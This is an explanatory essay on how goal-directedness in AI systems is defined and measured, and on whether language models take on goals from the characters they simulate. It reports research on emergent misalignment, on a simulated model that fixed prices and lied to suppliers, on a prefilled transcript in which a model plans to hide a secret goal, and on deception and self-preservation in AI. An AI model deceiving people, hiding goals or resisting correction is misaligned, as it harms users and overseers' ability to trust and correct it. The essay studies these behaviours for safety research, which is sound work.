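In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should choose left. On this definition, the mouse is an agent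 if it switches after learning about the ice, but not if it keeps choosing right.

Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning would behave differently only if somebody retrained them in a different environment. They treat a thermostat the same way. It won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

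The AlphaGo network looks like an agent to Orseau and colleagues, but Kenton and colleagues would generally not count it as one because its parameters are fixed. Whether it is an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues depends on what happens inside it. A language model is harder to classify. Its parameters are also fixed once training ends, but it can adapt to a change described in its input. If a user mentions that the left and right buttons have been swapped, it may well press the other one.

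### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). On this account, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing that goal.

This requires a prediction of how a system with the goal would behave, and systems can be good or bad at getting what they want. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole set of predictions, one for every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the most random policy that succeeds that often on average, since anything less random would assume something about the system besides its goal and its skill. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) They keep the prediction that fits best and compare it with guessing:

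MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here m is one of the predictions, and m(action | situation) is the probability it gives to the action that the system took. n is the number of available actions, so guessing gives each a probability of 1/n. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

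Take a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision like this, the most random policy at each level of success gives an action a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where β stands for skill. The predicted chance of going to the cheese is therefore e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). The best fit is β = log 2, which makes this chance 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, as it should be. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

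0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Guessing would give an average log probability of log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A perfect mouse is completely predictable, with an average of 0, so it scores 0.69. A mouse that picks a direction at random scores 0.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
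| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures the strength of the evidence that the mouse is after the cheese and not moving at random. Each trip by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is, so 20 trips raise them from even to about a million to one. Each trip by the 80% mouse multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, so after 20 trips they are typically 47 to 1.

The bottom half of the table follows from allowing β to be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs to it, and its behavior is just as unlikely to be accidental. Anyone who finds this odd can make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest in a footnote. But someone checking for hidden goals may want the unsigned score, because it also detects avoidance.

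A system also can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't affect. If the supposed goal is rain tomorrow, every policy does equally well, and the most random of them is to move at random. The goal therefore predicts the mouse's moves no better than guessing, so the score is 0 whatever the mouse does.

The measure avoids the triviality problem by restricting what the goal can be about. If the goal could be about the system's own actions, then "go right" would be fully goal-directed towards going right, and so would every other deterministic policy towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore look for goals about other things, such as who ends up with the cheese. They point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. We would need to pick something the text influences, such as what its readers come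 to believe.

When nobody knows a system's goal, one can search a large set of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. In a small simulated world with a cliff, researchers widened the target from one square to four. The best policy's score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since a larger target is easier to reach. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one it was given.

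The measure describes behaviour only in the situations where it was observed. On the four training cases in the corridor, the planner and the "go right" rule make identical moves, so both get the highest possible score for reaching the mark. They can be told apart only by moving the mark. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest measuring behaviour after changes to the environment, as Kenton and colleagues would. But they also criticise the earlier definition because it requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and the same mouse can count as an agent with the labels but not without them.

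### Is the goal in the system or in the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its first example is a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good, so an observer can't tell random wandering from the best possible search for cheese. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns.

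MEG handles all three cases. It gives a score of 0 because nothing the system does changes its success. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score anything could get in these cases, which leaves every behaviour equally goal-directed. That is true, but it seems right, because behaviour in a maze without cheese is no evidence of whether the mouse is pursuing cheese. They think the score in the black hole case depends on how one models it. If only falling in counts, the definition gives 0 directly. If falling in sooner is better, the mouse has some influence, and it is reasonable for the score to change.

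Their objection about detail is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. These goals would all produce the same run, so they get the same score. An experimenter can distinguish some of them, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread, but finer distinctions will always remain untested. The widened target by the cliff is an example from the measure's own results.

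It is also harder to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal when other agents are present. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating the second mouse as part of the environment would give wrong predictions as soon as it reacted to the first. MEG assumes a single agent, so it doesn't really work in such cases, which matters for AI systems that interact with people and with each other.

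Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the question either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of parameters can serve the same goal, so there is no single pattern to find. This evidence is rather weak, since most researchers probe activations instead of raw parameters, and probing activations did recover routes from the Sokoban network.

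Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, but they don't object to using the measures as practical tools. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a score shows what evidence a chosen set of variables provides. The remaining disagreement is therefore narrower than the title suggests. Once the observer has chosen the goal, the actions and the environment, the 80% mouse scores 0.19 no matter who calculates it. Such a measure may be enough for safety, provided that somebody thinks of the right goal to test.

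### Can't or won't?

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may have a poor sense of smell. MEG gives both mice a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability by comparing a model with what it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result).

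In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but a typical measurement is off by 10%. Averaging nine measurements would cut the error to a third. The researchers tested how well the model *can* measure by having it estimate the height of a single block in a separate task. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

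Suppose random towers average 15 cm in height, the simulated builder's towers 17.5 cm and the model's towers 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. On a task that involved moving blocks despite random disturbances, these two did as well as their abilities allowed even though their towers were imperfect, so how fully a model uses its abilities is distinct from how well it performs.

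The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little but still left it well short of what it could do. It did worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

These results suggest a fairly stable trait, but its name may be misleading because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops after one measurement may be doing what it was trained to do. A model with a low score could therefore still be strongly pursuing some other goal. The test also assumes that models put their full effort into short tasks, which is plausible but hard to check. All eight models are now well behind the best, so the ranking is out of date.

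### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested one model in more depth and also examined its activations. The model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose parameters anyone can download. It received a complete map of a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It did ten runs on each of 300 grids, which measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and ranged from open floor to mazes with only one route between any two squares.

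The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. On open floor it always chose a best move, but in the full mazes it did so only about two thirds of the time. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which makes the task harder. The model's performance didn't change significantly. The "go right" rule would have failed this test, so the model was evidently responding to where the goal was.

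The next grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of the runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

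One could say that the model has a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect instead that it learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and sometimes acts on this association even when keys are irrelevant to the task. The behaviour fits both explanations. Telling the model that picking up a key would make it lose might help distinguish them, since a habit should be less sensitive to that consequence than a goal.

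The researchers used probes to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason. The best probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. The resulting maps were blurred, but they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. A simple linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares correctly on grids where the more powerful one reached 75.7%. This makes the maps weaker evidence of what the model represents, because a powerful probe may compute part of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations.

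The decoded maps allow a fairer test of the model's choices, because a model pursuing a goal can still move the wrong way if its map is wrong. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves according to its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement must be chance, since two of the four directions often lie on a shortest route in open space. The moves also agreed slightly better with the real grid than with the decoded maps, so the maps are at best a rough version of whatever the model uses.

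Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, from the activations before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The maps became less accurate after reasoning. Reasoning seems to replace a vague representation of the whole route with a clearer one of the next step.

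None of this proves that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When the researchers patched in activations from a grid with the model or the goal in another place, the moves changed only if they patched every layer at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching a single layer at the kind of tokens where they had read the map had no effect. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, changing the plan changed the route.

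### The wrong goal or a hot mess?

Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether language models' mistakes fit this pattern or differ from one attempt to the next.

They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 7, and another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias, because its answer is always off by 3. The second model's error is all variance, because its answers average to 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the same split that works on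 probabilities.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually repeating each question at least 30 times. Some of the models also had to fix software bugs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

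Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks made smaller errors of both kinds, but bias shrank faster, which means the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

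Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is a reasonable reading of the data, but incoherence here means the share of error that comes from variance. If a model's bias falls faster than its variance, it becomes more incoherent even though it makes fewer errors of both kinds. Bias also doesn't imply a goal, since a system following the "go right" rule makes the same mistake every time without pursuing one.

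The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Every task used to measure bias had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training has rewarded the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. For example, a more capable version of the system trained to increase a bank balance would commit fraud more consistently, and its errors would look less random.

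## Does a model that imitates people take on their goals?

A language model could also pick up goals from its training text. People wrote most of that text to get something, such as a sale, an apology or the last word in an argument, and predicting it well means predicting what people with those aims will write next. Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, argues that the patterns a model learns therefore carry the writers' goals with them. Imitation might, for instance, strengthen a tendency towards self-preservation, a common theme in human writing. (This is one reason why Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor's training data to separate facts from reported claims.)

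A model that can imitate a goal may not have that goal, and the main accounts disagree about who or what has it.

### Guessing the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer some of what a passage's author believes and wants, and that this inference shapes what it writes next. In a toy experiment, an encyclopedia has three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe every statement on one list, type B authors believe every statement on another, and the third type believes both lists, including statements that contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles that didn't state the author's type and trained a small network on them to predict each next statement.

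Guessing the author's type helps predict the next statement. Suppose the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and an article opens with five statements from list A. A type B author can't have written it, and an author who believes both lists would open that way only one time in 32. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author is type A, and the next statement will almost certainly come from list A. After five statements, the best possible guesser would name the right type 97.9% of the time. A simple probe of the network's activations was right 98% of the time, although nobody had given the network explicit information about author types.

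When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time. But the network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, because its articles contradict each other. Andreas concludes that it is clearly not an agent, though it can easily be made to act like one.

Language models of that period showed a similar effect. Andreas describes a test by Lin and colleagues with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts that would help answer the questions, so they must have worked by changing the kind of author the model imitated.

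### Characters without a player

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people but have no goals of their own. Similarly, a model can write a scene in which a detective and a thief have opposite goals, and keep neither goal when the scene ends. janus calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. On this account, the characters behave as if they had goals, but the model doesn't share them. A model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability.

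Gwern has said that people who use such a model for long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus replies that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict and avoid being switched off. Training on a fixed collection of text doesn't encourage either behavior, just as fitting a forecaster to old records doesn't encourage it to start a bank run.

The reply assumes that training produced the predictor it was meant to produce. If an inner optimiser had formed instead, it could be using the characters to hide its own goals. The word "simulator" can also mislead people into thinking that a model works by reproducing the thoughts of the people who wrote its training text. Yudkowsky points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model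 would have to factor the product to predict the primes. So a model's abilities could exceed those of the people it imitates.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop the idea for chatbots. They use the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot needn't, because it only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

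Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is unsettled in the same way. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They conclude that the underlying model has no agency, beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions", though the characters can play at having all of these. They acknowledge that a chatbot that can make private notes could write down its object at the start. Many current models do reason in writing before they answer, so they can commit to an object or a plan for as long as they can read their notes.

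### Asking a predictor for useful text

One way to get good work from a model that predicts documents is to describe a document that would contain good work. For example, someone might write the title page of a brilliant research paper from 2060 and let the model continue. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and others, 2023) examines this approach and what could go wrong with it.

But an accurate predictor has to account for who would have written such a paper. Suppose that in 2060 people will write 90% of papers and AI systems with aims of their own will write 10%, but that an AI system's paper is 50 times as likely to contain a real solution. Among papers with a real solution, the ratio of AI-written to human-written papers would be 10 × 50 to 90 × 1, so AI systems would have written about 85% of them. A perfect predictor asked for a solution would then usually write what one of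 those systems would write, including anything meant to mislead the reader. These numbers are invented, but asking for a better answer can select a more dangerous author in this way, much as drawing more business strategies made fraud more likely to win.

*Simulators* argues that having a model predict a finished paper from top to bottom is a poor way to solve a hard problem, because the paper doesn't show the false starts that led to it. Having the model predict a process of careful work would be better.

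### The Assistant as a character

These accounts mostly concern models trained only to predict text, but companies train their chatbots further. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback were consistently worse at predicting text than the models they started from. Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between the model and its characters may break down after such training.

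In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think that the distinction mostly still holds. To make a chatbot, developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they like. On their account, this refines the model's picture of one of the many characters it can already simulate, and the chatbot's behaviour depends largely on that character's traits.

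This would explain some odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. In one experiment, a model was trained on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training had included no examples of this. It had apparently learned a fact about a character and used it to play that character.

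Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals, and they describe several possibilities:

| View | What has the goals |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network runs like a neutral engine |
| Router | The characters, plus perhaps a simple learned mechanism that chooses between them |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who is playing the Assistant |
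| Author or narrative | An implied author, or the plot of the story the Assistant is in |
| Shoggoth (a tentacled alien creature) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own alien reasons |

A router that switches between characters could deceive users even if no character lies. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know about them, so someone who examined only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

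The evidence doesn't clearly favour one view. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, and it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. A network with its own coherent goals might be expected to show them there, so this counts somewhat against the shoggoth view. But the researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a probability puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. When predicting the user's next word, the model gave "heads", which meant the puzzle, a probability of 88%, and "tails" only 1%. The version without chatbot training gave each side about 50% across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, which wouldn't happen in a pure predictor. Either the network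 has come to share those preferences, or the character's traits affect everything the network writes.

The main theoretical reason to think a model's goals belong to the characters it simulates is that training tends to reuse what a network has already learned. A model that can simulate thousands of people with goals doesn't need to develop a new kind of agency to answer emails politely. But networks trained from scratch to play chess pursue wins without imitating anyone, so agency can also come from reward alone. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken their account, though they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025.

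### Insecure code and villainous answers

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) provides striking evidence about characters. They further trained well-behaved chatbots on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

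Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models with the same data. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
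| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The flaws in the code account for the whole drop in the two GPT models. Qwen3 lost 11 points after training on secure code and 32 after training on insecure code, so perhaps a third of its drop came from the extra training itself.

Training on bad advice can produce the same effect as training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it in GPT-4o with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Good advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers also produced the effect. In *Do Emergent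 Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on questions outside those subjects.

### Evidence about a character

The persona selection account explains this as an inference about what kind of character would give the answers in the training data. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is decent rather than malicious, and that a decent assistant leaves a security flaw in 1% of its programs while a malicious one does so in 50%. Each flawed program in the training data then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The probability of malice is 34% after one such program and 96% after two. A malicious character would also give malicious answers about money and politics, so the change spreads to other subjects.

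If the user asked for a flawed program, both characters would write one, so writing it doesn't change the odds of either. This matches the harmless result for teaching examples. Developers now use the same idea in a method called inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that producing it isn't evidence that the Assistant is bad.

In this example, a sound program is evidence of decency and roughly halves the odds of malice. A mixed dataset would therefore raise those odds only if more than about 15% of its programs were flawed. Wang and colleagues did find a threshold when they mixed good and bad data. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health advice was wrong. The calculation shouldn't be taken literally, though. Marks and colleagues think treating further training as pure updating on evidence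 goes somewhat beyond what the experiments support.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the character inside GPT-4o by breaking its activations down into 2.1 million features. They found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was usually most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. In the mixed datasets, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any of the test answers had changed. Some of the reasoning models wrote about having a "bad boy" persona before they answered.

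*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Training models on human-written documents that strongly activated those features didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training them on the same content rewritten as requests and replies did. This would be expected if the same words are evidence about a villain when he speaks them in a novel, but about the Assistant when they appear in a reply.

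Some researchers don't accept that a persona is involved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an explanation by Wyse and colleagues, in which the trained models follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in the user's prompt. Costa and Vicente think that the ability to play characters is itself damaged. They had models play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models trained on insecure code were also less consistent when they answered the same question several times as the same person. These results don't rule out a shift towards a villainous persona, though it may be a crude one.

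### Does the character persist?

A person keeps a goal from one conversation to the next. A character created by a prompt disappears with the prompt, but further training changes the network's parameters, so the effects of that training can appear in every conversation. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether the same character appears across different tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, measured how harmful its answers were and asked it about itself.

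Given descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, the models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned one as resembling them in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one, even though the worst of their ten answers to each question was harmful for 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions respectively. When the insecure code model had to pick which of two answers it was more likely to give, it picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own very harmful ones only 14% of the time.

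So harmful behaviour can carry over to new subjects without the model describing itself as harmful. This is some evidence against the idea that training selects a single, coherent villain, and it makes asking a model about its intentions an unreliable safety test. Even the models that said they were misaligned may only have been answering as a misaligned character would.

The change also seems easy to reverse, at least in these experiments. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 secure programs, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of good health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. We might expect an agent determined to keep its goals to resist such retraining, but this model showed no sign of doing so.

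### When the play has real effects

Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model has any goals, but they think a character it plays can still be dangerous if the chatbot can send emails or use a bank account. A villain in a story harms only other characters, but a user whom such a chatbot tricks into sending money loses real money, even if the swindler was only a role.

Carrying out the model's outputs also changes how the character behaves. In a story, the model makes up what happens next. If its outputs go to a real bank, the bank's reply becomes part of the text. When the bank refuses a transfer, the model has to predict how the swindler would respond. A good imitation of someone who adapts to obstacles will also adapt to them. The swindler is then an agent, even if the network is not, by the test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

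A played goal still differs from a goal of the network's own. On the simulator view, nothing in the network tries to bring a character back after the conversation ends. Characters also follow the logic of stories, in which the ambitious villain often makes a fatal mistake, though nobody should rely on that for safety. The most important difference may be that a played goal is harder to coordinate across conversations. Shanahan and colleagues ask whether a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct would try to preserve the computers it runs on, all the current conversations, or only the one it is in. If the answer varies between conversations, the character's efforts won't achieve much together. A long campaign needs either the same goal in each conversation, which further training can supply, or at least notes that pass the goal on, which can be kept in a shared file.

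### Reading too much into a script

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) object that reports of AI systems scheming against their users are over-interpretations of role play. An example from Marks and colleagues shows how role play could look like scheming. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep the goal hidden. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about dangerous AI, and the opening they supplied strongly suggested such a story.

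The objection is a good argument against inferring a lasting goal from a transcript, but it has much less bearing on whether the behaviour is dangerous. Marks and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers. A real business run this way would have broken the law, whether the model was playing a ruthless manager or had become one.

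The reason a chatbot says something false matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere. Shanahan and colleagues suggest ways to tell the reasons apart. A chatbot that is making something up will give widely varying answers when someone regenerates its response, while one that has learned something false will give much the same answer each time. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may also repeat itself, but what it says should depend on what the listener knows. They imagine a chatbot selling a car to two buyers, one who knows its mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. A dishonest seller would lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so an investigator can detect the deception by playing both buyers.

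An investigator could test a report of scheming in a similar way, by removing the secret goal from the prompt, changing the setting so that it no longer resembles a familiar story, and repeating the test many times. If the model was playing a role, the scheming should fade as these cues disappear, whereas a goal should persist even when nothing in the text calls for it. Steering experiments like those on the toxic persona feature can't replace this test, because they show that a pattern in the activations controls the behaviour, but not that the behaviour will carry over to situations unlike the model's training.

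## Why do people build agents out of learned functions?

A learned function has no effect until something calls it and acts on its output. In most of today's agents, ordinary code does both. Davis guessed that agents would come from people building them on purpose, with learned functions as parts. Engineers have been doing this since at least 2013, first for games and later for paid work. The parts of such a system are fairly easy to tell apart, so we can usually find where its goal is stored.

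### A game player made from estimates

The entries in Q-learning's table, called Q-values, estimate the total reward that will follow each action. Later rewards count for less, by a fixed factor per step. After every action, the method replaces or adjusts the old estimate using

new estimate = reward + factor × (highest Q-value in the next situation).

Suppose the system learns Q-values in the same five-square corridor, with the mark on square 5, a reward of 1 for reaching it and a factor of 0.9. The table of Q-values starts with zeros, and the system wanders at random. When it first steps right from square 4, it gets the reward, and the entry for that move becomes 1. The next time it steps right from square 3, it gets no reward, but it lands on a square whose best entry is 1, so the entry for that move becomes 0.9. The entries for stepping right from squares 2 and 1 later become 0.81 and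 about 0.73. Stepping left from square 4 is also worth 0.81, since the system then has to come back. A system that always takes the action with the highest entry can now walk to the mark from any square without simulating the walk.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a neural network in place of the table and used it to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. During training, the system repeats four steps:

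1. Code passes the last four screens to the network, which returns a Q-value for each possible action.
2. Code picks the action with the highest Q-value, or sometimes a random one, so that the system keeps trying new things.
3. The game carries out the action and returns the next screen and the change in score.
4. Code stores what happened, draws 32 stored steps at random, works out the new estimate for each and moves the network's parameters slightly towards those estimates.

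The network only estimates the value of each action, and a single line of code turns those estimates into actions. The actions then determine what new data the network learns from. If "left" has the highest value, most new data will come from the left-hand side of the screen, which is one reason to mix randomly chosen old steps into the training data.

The reward defines the agent's goal. Mnih and colleagues based it on the change in the game's score, but counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 because the games use very different scales. A move that earned 10 points therefore counted as much as one that earned 1,000, so the reward did not quite match the goal of getting a high score. The system still outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one game could not play another well,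 so a new goal required new training.

### Two estimates and a search

AlphaZero relies more on ordinary code. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a single network that fits two functions. For any position, it gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

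The search simulates many continuations of the game. At each point it favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, which have led to good estimates and which it has not tried often. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the move probabilities control the breadth of the search and the estimated result controls its depth, since the search can use the estimate instead of playing to the end. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

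Training also uses the search results to improve the network. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 70% and a bishop move 30%, but the knight move loses a piece. In 100 continuations, the search might try the knight move 20 times and the bishop move 80 times. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 20% and 80%, and its estimate of the result towards the actual result of the game, so the next search starts from a better guess. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes, the search makes new games slightly better than the ones the network has learned from.

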